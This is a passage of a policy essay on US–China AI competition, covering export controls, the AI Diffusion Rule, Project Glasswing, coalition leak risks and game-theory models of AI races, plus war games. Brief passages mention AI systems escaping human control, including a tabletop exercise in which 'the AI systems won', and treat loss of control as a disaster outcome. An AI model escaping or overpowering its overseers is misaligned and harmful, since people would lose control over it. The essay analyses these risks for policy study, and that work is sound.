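Suppose a country that is behind could match the leader's current models in 24 months with chips it makes itself, 12 months with rented or smuggled chips, or 7 months by copying the leader's outputs. These numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for China.

If the country takes the fastest route, which is copying, it is seven months behind. Cutting off rented and smuggled chips does not lengthen that lag, because the country would be copying anyway.

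Progress from the routes might instead add up. Each month the country would cover 1/24 of the distance with its own chips, 1/12 with rented or smuggled ones and 1/7 by copying. The total is just over a quarter of the distance, so the country would catch up in 3.7 months, and closing any one route would slow it down.

A laboratory also needs chips to learn from the answers it copies, so neither picture is quite right. In a third version of the example, copying therefore takes 7 months with rented or smuggled chips but 14 months with only domestic chips. The table shows how many months it takes to catch up in each version.

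| Routes closed | Fastest route only | Routes add up | Copying needs chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3.7 | 7 |
| Rented and smuggled chips | 7 | 5.4 | 14 |
| Copying | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Both | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The last column is closest to how Chinese laboratories seem to work. Chip controls help there even though copying is the fastest route. In all three columns, closing both routes gains more time than the sum of the gains from closing each one alone. This is the best argument for combining the measures.

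However, this gain depends on domestic chipmaking remaining a slow way to catch up. If it took 10 months instead of 24, closing the other two routes would leave the lagging country 10 months behind instead of 7. The leader would gain only three months, despite spending heavily and losing much goodwill.

Stolen weights are an exception. Running a stolen model for hacking takes so few chips that only good security would help.

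The United States cannot close the other routes alone, because many of the rented chips are in Southeast Asia and China's own chips depend on Dutch and Japanese machines. It has to offer other governments something in return for their help.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the most detailed attempt to combine security, export controls and alliances. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but eased this requirement depending on the country and the security of the data centre.

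Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and ten members of the European Union, could generally buy chips without a licence if the buyer promised not to pass them on. China and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect a refusal. Every other country had a quota of chips equal to about 50,000 H100s up to the end of 2027, or twice that if its government promised to protect the chips. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year, did not count towards the quota.

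A company in the middle group could get far more by making its data centre secure. Its limit in each country would rise from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. The conditions were strict:

- An independent assessor had to check the data centre every year.
- Rooms with servers could have no windows, and guards had to patrol around the clock unless sensors protected the perimeter.
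- Anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, army or intelligence services could not have unescorted access.
- If someone could extract a model's weights through a connection within six months, the company had to restrict what that connection could do.

Even then, the company would have stayed behind, because the Bureau of Industry and Security set these limits about a year, or one generation, below the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need. The rule offered most of America's partners a secure position, but one behind the leaders.

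The Bureau restricted the export of chips and of the weights of the largest closed models, but it left a large gap by placing no new limits on using those models over the internet. A Chinese laboratory could have gone on collecting the models' answers.

According to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025), the US chip quotas applied to 17 EU members, and people in the industry feared they would harm plans to train models on European supercomputers. The *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, warned of "artificial divisions" in the single market. PISM, a Polish foreign-policy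 institute, expected the rule to hold back data centres in countries like Poland and strain relations within the EU, in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*.

These governments had a point, because goods cross borders inside the EU without customs checks, and a quota for Poland but not for Germany would have been awkward to enforce. Poland and the Baltic states are also among America's most loyal allies in NATO. But the Bureau also had reason to warn that chips and models could leak even from an ally with strong export controls.

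The rule was never tested, because the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, the month companies would have had to start complying (from the 15th), amid what Morrison Foerster describes as protests from industry and allies. The resentment remained, and when Washington cut off access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, Virkkunen again said that Europe was "not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

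### Sharing AI for cyber defence

Allies can also share AI without shipping chips or weights. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries would join, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining.

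TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names 14 of the countries, citing a Financial Times report. Twelve of them had been on the Diffusion Rule's list of close allies, and the other two were Switzerland and India. None was in eastern Europe. Judging by the countries named, a private company had chosen much the same group as the Biden administration. Britain was also included. On 9 June the telecoms company BT became the first British member to disclose its membership publicly, according to Computer Weekly's *BT looks to strengthen network defences with Project Glasswing* (2026).

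The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed, and it described checking, reporting and patching the flaws as the bottleneck. Many partners were also using the model to write patches. But finding a flaw protects nobody until it is fixed, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank that works on relations with Europe, describes in *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* how the EU negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency in early June. Shortly afterwards, the American order of 12 June shut the model off. More than 100 senior cyber experts from the United States and allied countries signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions. When Washington began to lift them, it gave American organisations access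 first.

Glasswing is the best example of security and alliances helping each other. Its security requirements keep careless organisations out, and those that get in receive something useful. Anthropic has reported no attempts to distill the Mythos models. But the approach is hard to scale. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will eventually need AI of this kind, and no company can vet that many as carefully as Anthropic vetted 200.

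### Singapore: partner and suspected smuggling route

Singapore was one of the seven original signatories of Pax Silica, and the only one in Southeast Asia. Ang (2025), in *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*, quotes a local economist who called the country "precisely the kind of 'trusted node'" that Washington wanted. Another academic told Ang that Singapore could expect a say in joint ventures, some protection from supply shocks and access to the latest AI technology.

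On 15 November 2026 Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising to protect sensitive technology from illicit transfer. The next day the US Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore.

Washington had reasons for its new rule on AI chip exports, since Megaspeed, the company whose chips Nvidia could not fully account for in 2025, is based in Singapore. But the rule exempts companies with American headquarters, so Amazon, Microsoft and Google can expand in Singapore on easier terms than Singaporean firms. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, calls the result a "two-tier operating environment". Singapore's membership of Pax Silica did not earn its own companies an exemption.

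Singapore's public response to the rule was mild, with two ministries saying they were studying it, talking to affected companies and exploring with American officials how Singaporean firms could get "trusted access". The Home Affairs ministry was more critical about the smuggling investigations. It said the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests, especially over the server maker Supermicro, Garekar reports. If that is accurate, the United States restricted a partner over smuggling while doing little to help that partner investigate it.

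### Larger coalitions leak more

Each new member of an alliance contributes something, but also gives thieves and smugglers another target. How much this added risk matters depends on what the members share.

Suppose, again using an invented number, that each member has a 2% chance per year of letting a shared model's weights leak. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 1 − 0.98⁷, or 13%, with seven members, and 40% with 25. One leak is enough, because the thief can copy the file without limit. In 2025 the Bureau gave this as a reason for normally refusing licences for weights.

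If smugglers divert chips from one coalition member, say 5,000 of them, China gains only those chips, whereas a single stolen copy of a model's weights gives it the whole model. A large coalition that shares chips is therefore much less risky than one that shares weights. Letting partners use a model over the internet is safer than either, though it leaves them dependent on whoever runs it.

Members also bring uneven benefits. Gabai (2026), in *From Pax Americana to Pax Silica*, points out that South Korea and the Netherlands control things nobody else can supply, while other partners contribute energy, money or logistics. The twentieth member probably adds customers and perhaps minerals, but not another irreplaceable supplier like ASML. This suggests sharing secrets within a small inner group and trading with a wider outer one. Gabai expected roughly this arrangement, with the United States,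 South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain at the centre. Gabai also expected the EU to stay outside Pax Silica, but it joined three months later.

Gabai distinguishes allies, who help design the system, from clients, who get chips and services under rules made elsewhere and can lose access to them. Governments in the outer group will notice which they are. Singapore signed up as an ally and now looks more like a client. Tighter rules stop some smuggling, but they also remove some of the benefits that persuaded members to join, and members that expect little benefit have less reason to police their own companies.

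Washington could ease this problem by tying access to what a country or company does. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Polish or Singaporean data centre could earn a much larger limit by meeting the security standards, so better security would have allowed a larger coalition. Partners took offence at the rule's list of favoured countries, which they could not change. The November rule also allows this approach, since officials could grant licences quickly to Singaporean companies that know their customers.

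The German Marshall Fund wants a transatlantic working group where governments could settle such disputes before anyone loses access. At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI went further and asked for an American-led coalition that would combine access to advanced models with chip controls against adversaries. American companies would be the main sellers in such a coalition, so they have a commercial reason to support it.

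### China's answer

China mines 69% of the world's rare earths and refines an even larger share. In 2025 it used this position against the United States twice.

| | What Washington had just done | What Beijing did | What Washington then gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **April 2025** | Sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods | Required export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them | Cut the tariffs in May and withdrew new limits on chip-design software by July |
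| **October 2025** | Extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms | Extended the licences to five more rare earths and to some goods made abroad | Postponed the blacklist extension for a year and halved a 20% tariff |

Byrappa and colleagues conclude that Beijing's controls forced Washington to compromise on tariffs. They quote Treasury Secretary Bessent, who said the October move "pointed a bazooka at the supply chains" of the free world. Beijing also made concessions. It lowered its own tariffs in May and postponed the October licence requirements, but kept those from April.

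The concessions went beyond tariffs. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in July 2025 that Washington had included renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in the trade deal over magnets. Lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also mattered, so it is hard to say how much the magnets contributed. But the main chip controls of 2022 and 2023 survived. China used its control over minerals to win some minor concessions and make Washington more careful about adding new restrictions.

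China imposed both rounds of controls before Pax Silica was created in December 2025, so neither was a response to it. Byrappa and colleagues describe the coalition as a response to the controls, meant to stop China from blackmailing the United States in this way again. Gabai lists restrictions on gallium, germanium and graphite among Beijing's responses to Pax Silica, but China introduced those in 2023. The only other responses Gabai lists are an expanded blacklist of foreign companies and complaints that the coalition is decoupling under another name.

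Alliances could make export controls easier to sustain, because members with mines and refineries would weaken China's best means of retaliation, but this will take years. As of April, Byrappa and colleagues thought that recruiting Canada, Taiwan and the Netherlands would fill every gap in the coalition's supply chain except rare-earth refining. Until members fill that gap too, China can punish the whole coalition for what the US does. In 2025, Suzuki reportedly had to stop making its Swift car in Japan because the April licences held up parts.

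China has also proposed an organisation of its own. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. He spoke three days after the White House published its plan to export American AI to allies, and almost five months before Pax Silica. The proposal must have been in preparation before either, so it is better understood as a competing offer than as retaliation.

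The organisation cannot offer its members chips as good as Nvidia's, but it can still affect the American coalition by giving governments such as Kazakhstan, which joined both groups, an alternative if Washington's terms are too strict.

### Whether defensive measures alone provoke Beijing

China's main restrictions on mineral exports all followed attempts to restrict its access to technology or markets. The 2023 licences for gallium and germanium followed the chip controls. In December 2024, China banned exports of both metals to the United States, one day after Washington restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory. The two rounds of mineral restrictions in 2025 followed tariffs and a longer blacklist.

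During the same years, American laboratories tightened their security, prosecutors convicted the Google engineer Linwei Ding, and Anthropic shared Mythos with foreign defenders. China is not known to have restricted any exports in response. This fits Jervis's view that fortifications alarm neighbouring states less than weapons do.

There is little evidence, though. No American laboratory is known to have adopted the strictest level of security that RAND describes, so Beijing has not yet had to react to it. A government that relies on spying would also have little reason to complain publicly about better security, and might send more spies instead.

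This is most likely to change over distillation. When a company blocks fake accounts, it only protects its own model, and China has so far responded to the accusations by denying them. But China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Sanctions on Moonshot or Alibaba, of the kind CNAS proposes, would probably count as such an attempt, and China could respond by withholding magnet exports again.

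## Whether a protected lead makes the race safer

Anthropic wants a longer American lead partly so that developers have more time to work on safety. Katzke and Futerman expect that a rival that sees the lead growing will do something desperate. Both predictions concern how two states behave as the gap between them changes, which several groups of researchers have tried to work out with game theory.

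### What the models have in common

In all of the models, two states can race to build a powerful technology. The winner gains an advantage over the loser, but either state's work may cause a disaster that hurts both. In most of the models, each state decides how careful to be. Precautions slow a state down, so a more careful state is less likely to win. The exception is a model of technology-sharing deals, in which states choose only whether to do research and how much knowledge to share.

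A few quantities determine what the states do:

- Capability is how good a state is at building the technology before it gives up any speed for safety. The gap is the difference between the two states' capabilities.
- Safety is how many precautions a state takes, from none (0) to full (1).
- Enmity is how much a state loses if its rival wins without causing a disaster. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and near 1 it thinks losing is almost as bad as a disaster.
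- Decisiveness is how reliably the better performer wins. In a race with low decisiveness, a weaker state can win by luck.

The models also differ in whether each state knows how capable its rival is. None of them includes chip controls, spies or allies, so applying them to current policy takes some judgement.

### How long a lead has to be

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In the easiest case to solve, both states know the gap between them and the better performer always wins.

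Suppose enmity is 0.8. A safe defeat is then worth only 0.2 of a safe victory, so the laggard would rather win with a fifth of the leader's precautions than let the leader win. The leader has to stay ahead of a laggard willing to cut corners that far. If the leader's safety is *s*, the laggard will go down to (1 − enmity) × *s*, which means the leader gives up enmity × *s* more capability than the laggard does. It can afford this only if its lead is at least that large, so:

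leader's safety = gap ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

The lead is measured here as a fraction of the delay that full precautions would cause. To convert it to months, suppose that delay is a year. The table shows the chance of disaster for different leads.

| Leader's advantage | Bitter rivals (enmity 0.8) | Milder rivals (enmity 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 79% | 58% |
| 6 months | 38% | 0% |
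| 12 months | 0% | 0% |

These odds show how much of the danger remains at each gap. They are not realistic, because in the model a winner that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Against a bitter rival, the leader needs a lead of almost ten months before it can be fully careful.

This is good support for the claim that a lead gives time for safety, but it also suggests that the current lead may be too short. Chinese models were about four to eight months behind in mid-2026. If full precautions took two years, the upper end of what Amodei hopes to gain, the leader would need a lead of about 19 months against a bitter rival. That is within Anthropic's projected range of 12 to 24 months, but a lead at the bottom of that range would be too short.

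The calculation treats the leading country as a single actor, but American companies also race each other. The relevant lead is therefore each company's lead over its closest competitor, American or Chinese, which could be a few weeks.

The calculation also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption and find that both states become less careful when the loser's tests are dangerous too, because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions while its rival gets part of the benefit. AI looks more like this version, since a model six months behind the best could still escape control or help a terrorist.

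### Decisive races and what rivals know

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a tiny advantage settles who wins. Any precaution can then greatly reduce a state's chance of winning. States have less reason to cut corners when luck largely determines the winner, because doing so gains them little.

They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was achievable. The United States spent heavily on the project and later went ahead with the first test, even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The story fits the model, but the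 war also got much bigger between 1940 and 1942, which could explain most of the change by itself.

AI may be closer to the later stage. Anthropic and others believe that more chips reliably produce better models. If they are right, the race is more decisive than one that depends on a lucky discovery, so a close race is more dangerous.

Learning how capable a rival is can make a race safer or more dangerous. If one side is far ahead, the other learns that it has little chance of winning and stops taking risks, but if the race is close, both learn that a small sacrifice of safety could win it. Overall, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy only in very decisive races. In their main simulation, openness becomes the more dangerous condition when a performance advantage worth a tenth of full precautions gives a state about a 65% chance of winning.

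Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the late 1950s as their example of secrecy in a lopsided race. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. The United States rushed to build its own, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviets had four. Their example of a close race in the open is the space race, which sped up after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in public view. These cases make the theory easier to follow but don't test it, because the researchers chose one case for each situation.

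Better security at AI laboratories would hide methods and weights, but not necessarily capability, because companies publish benchmark results and sell their models. A leader could therefore protect its AI system and still choose how much to reveal about what the system can do. If the model of the race is right, a leader that is far ahead should let its rival know, while one that is barely ahead has more reason to keep quiet.

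### A hostile laggard within reach

In the models discussed so far, a longer lead only makes the race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds an important exception. In its model, states learn more over many rounds of the race. In each round a state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that waits long enough will master the technology and can then use it safely, unless its rival wins first.

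In one analogy, the states are runners near the finish. Two runners who are level each have a fair chance of winning without cheating. One who is hopelessly far behind gives up. The runner most tempted to take a shortcut is in between, too far back to win honestly but close enough that a shortcut might work.

Some simplified arithmetic shows why. Suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it waits, and that disaster counts as a loss of 1, defeat as a loss equal to enmity, and victory as no loss. If the laggard deploys what it has now, it faces an 11% chance of disaster, a figure from one of Stafford and colleagues' examples.

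If the laggard also has a 50% chance of winning, the remaining 39% is ordinary defeat. Its expected loss is then 0.11 + 0.39 × enmity, which is lower than the loss from certain defeat when enmity is above 0.18. If its chance of winning is only 5%, enmity has to be above 0.69. So the laggard gambles if it has a decent chance of success and strongly dislikes losing.

If this laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, at a risk of 1% instead of 11%, so narrowing the gap makes everyone safer. But when enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits while it is behind, and the danger rises once it catches up.

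Using a lead to improve safety has a drawback, because a laggard with inferior technology has its best chance when the leader delays deployment. In the model, the leader may respond by deploying something riskier itself, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

It's debatable how well this describes AI. An American company can delay a public release while its own staff and selected defenders use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A rival that then rushes out a weaker model gains customers, but not a decisive military advantage. The danger is greater if being careful means not training the next model at all.

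The model also suggests that half-effective export controls could be worse than either strong controls or none. Strong controls might leave China so far behind that gambling would be pointless, while half-effective ones might leave it just far enough behind to be tempted to gamble. Stafford and colleagues say that outside countries could, in some circumstances, make the world safer by helping a laggard catch up or by helping the leader get further ahead. But they warn against applying this too generally, and think reducing enmity may work better. In their model, more enmity never makes the race safer.

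Their other surprising result is that research making a technology somewhat safer can raise the total risk, because states become willing to use versions they had been avoiding. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than a 17% chance of disaster, and neither ever does if the chance is above about 20%. Research that cut the danger from 21% to 16% would therefore make disaster more likely overall. Further improvements would eventually reduce the total risk. Bitter rivals tend to deploy dangerous versions anyway, so safety research is more likely to reduce the risk between them. This result weakens the case for a lead only if developers use the extra time for partial fixes and then treat those fixes as permission to go ahead.

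### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also use its advantage to persuade the laggard to cooperate. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the laggard gives up trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the strategic situation. In return, each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one. The gap stays the same, and if either side cheats, the race resumes.

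Both sides can gain from this. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for the research. There are also fewer accidents, because only one state is experimenting and it shares only what it has already tested.

The deal works only if both sides prefer it to racing. In Stafford and Trager's example, a laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. When the laggard is two discoveries behind, both sides keep the deal. When it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing because it no longer fears being overtaken.

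The range depends on the stakes. If losing does only a quarter as much harm as in that example, the leader won't share, whatever the gap. If ordinary AI brings few benefits, a laggard far enough behind gives up with or without a deal. If the benefits are very large, no deal works, because neither side will forgo them. AI that is far from transformative already earns large revenues, so this last possibility is a real concern.

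Paying a laggard cash to stop racing is sometimes less reliable than sharing knowledge with it. A laggard that takes the money falls further behind, and eventually the leader has no reason to keep paying. If the laggard expects this, it will refuse the deal at the start. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to threaten to race again.

Stafford and Trager's example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the weapons, including several that could have built them, objected and won guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology before the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in 1968. At least 40 countries can now build a bomb, but only nine have one. The treaty is probably part of the reason, though alliances and security guarantees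 also mattered. Some studies also find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, which is a worry for a similar deal on AI.

This model is a problem for Anthropic's claim that talks with Beijing would go best when the American lead is large. A large lead may make China more willing to accept a deal, but it also makes Washington less willing to offer one or to keep it. China would have good reason to doubt an American promise it could no longer enforce.

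Better security would help this kind of bargain, because a rival that can steal secrets has less reason to bargain for them. Export controls could help too, if the United States was willing to lift them in return for restraint. Stafford and Trager count refraining from export controls as a way of sharing technology. By that definition, the United States began sharing when it approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but in return it asked for a 25% tariff rather than limits on Chinese AI.

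### When each side would choose to pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when self-interest would lead two states to stop developing superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, while a winner that paused has no such risk. The 15% figure is loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. Unlike in the earlier models, a disaster can be much worse than defeat.

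The formulas give the outcome for any lead. The table assumes that the winner takes everything, that luck plays a fairly small part, and that a state that pauses loses six months of progress, a figure used only for illustration.

| Leader's advantage | A disaster is twice as bad as victory is good | A disaster is five times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both pause or both race: 0% or 15% risk | Both pause or both race: 0% or 15% |
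| 4 months | Both race: 15% | Both pause: 0% |
| 8 months | Leader pauses, laggard races: 6% | Both pause: 0% |
| 20 months | Leader pauses, laggard races: 0.4% | Both pause: 0% |

In the middle column, a short lead is the worst position. Two equal states could agree to pause, because each would keep an even chance of winning. With a gap of four months, the laggard would probably lose after a joint pause, so it prefers to race. The leader can't safely pause alone either, because a six-month pause would put it behind. With a gap of eight months, the leader can pause alone and still probably win. The laggard keeps racing, but the risk falls because it is unlikely to win.

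The right-hand column shows how much the outcome depends on fear of disaster. If both governments think losing control would be more than about 4.2 times as bad as winning would be good, any laggard will pause once the leader does. A lead then helps in a different way, because a leader that is safely ahead pauses whatever its rival does, while equals might both race, each expecting the other to.

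Sharing the benefits of AI also makes a pause more attractive. If the loser could expect 30% of what the winner gets, the figure of 4.2 would fall to 2.6. This is a point in favour of the part of Amodei's entente plan that offers benefits to rivals, provided Beijing believes the offer.

The results are sensitive to the role of luck, though. If luck matters twice as much, both states in the middle column pause at a lead of four or eight months, but at 20 months the laggard goes back to racing and the risk rises from zero to about 2%. Because the results change this easily, the model can't be used to decide how many months of lead to aim for.

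Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, which would make a pause more likely. They cite opinion polls, warnings from scientists, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the international summits that followed. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The AI incident hotline that Trump and Xi agreed to in 2026 is better evidence of shared concern, but Trump has also dismissed calls for a slowdown.

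### Attacks and miscalculation

All of these models are about accidents. In them, a laggard can deploy a dangerous system but can't bomb the leader's data centres, the response that Katzke and Futerman feared and that Hendrycks and colleagues hoped to turn into a deterrent. A lead that lowers the risk of an accident could therefore raise the risk of an attack.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps raises a different problem with using a lead to slow down. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she argues that the main danger is the long period before artificial general intelligence arrives, when nobody knows how close anyone is and governments may miscalculate. Faster development would shorten that period. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that uncertainty about who will win makes states more careful, but they study accidents, while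 Kreps worries about governments misjudging each other. Both could be right, in which case slowing down would make accidents less likely but leave more time for a war to start by mistake.

### What players do in war games

In war games, people play the role of the states in these models. *Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise in which teams play governments, mainly the United States and China, and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators ran 43 games over about four years and had concluded by 2024 that cybersecurity was critical to how the race went and that international agreements were often fragile.

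That fits the concern that a leader with weak security may not keep its lead for long. But a game's designers decide how hard it is to steal a model and what the thief gains, so the number of thefts reflects those choices as much as real-world conditions.

The same problem affects *Beyond human control* (2025), a TIME article about a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players' decision shows that a total embargo appealed to people with relevant experience. But the moderator decided that the risk of invasion had risen, so the session isn't evidence that an embargo would raise it.

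Two runs of another game, the AI Futures tabletop exercise, came closer to testing whether it matters who is ahead. In one, a competent American government that was very worried about AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's government was the competent and worried one, but it had much less leverage over everyone else, and the AI systems won easily. This fits the idea that caution is more useful when the country in the lead is the cautious one, though two games are very weak evidence.

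*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise in which players advised the US president. In the scenario, players first learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have built it already and asked for government support.

Players who thought being first would bring a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about losing control of AI were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. States behave in roughly the same way in the formal models, where their choices depend on how decisive a lead would be and how much they fear disaster. The split among players also suggests that advisers with the same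 intelligence reports could give a president opposing advice.

But nobody in that exercise played China, so it can't show how a laggard would respond. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe a later series in the same RAND programme, with 119 participants across ten runs, in another report called *Infinite Potential*. The scenario was a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus, so that series didn't test the effect of a lead either.

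War games are useful for finding options that planners have missed and for seeing which arguments persuade experienced people. They can't provide probabilities, because the players know that nothing terrible will happen, have a few hours to make decisions that would take governments months, and may take risks just to see what the moderator does.

### When a lead helps and when it provokes

A lead gives the leader time for safety if it is longer than the delay that precautions require, the leader uses the time to take those precautions, and the rival cannot win with what it already has while the leader waits. A lead makes the rival reckless if the rival hates losing, believes the race will be decisive, and is close enough for a gamble to work.

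China is capable enough to be a dangerous laggard, but its leaders may not believe the race is decisive, since they show little sign of racing to superintelligence. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories has little reason to gamble on an unsafe system just because it is six months behind. If Chinese leaders came to see superintelligence as close and decisive, a six-month gap would be much more dangerous.

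A measure that lengthens the lead can still make the race less safe if it increases enmity. Suppose again that full precautions take a year, and that the leader is six months ahead with enmity at 0.6. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula, the leader can maintain 83% of full safety. If tougher chip controls lengthened the lead to seven and a half months but raised enmity to 0.8, it could maintain only 78%. Better security at the laboratories could protect the same lead with less effect on enmity.
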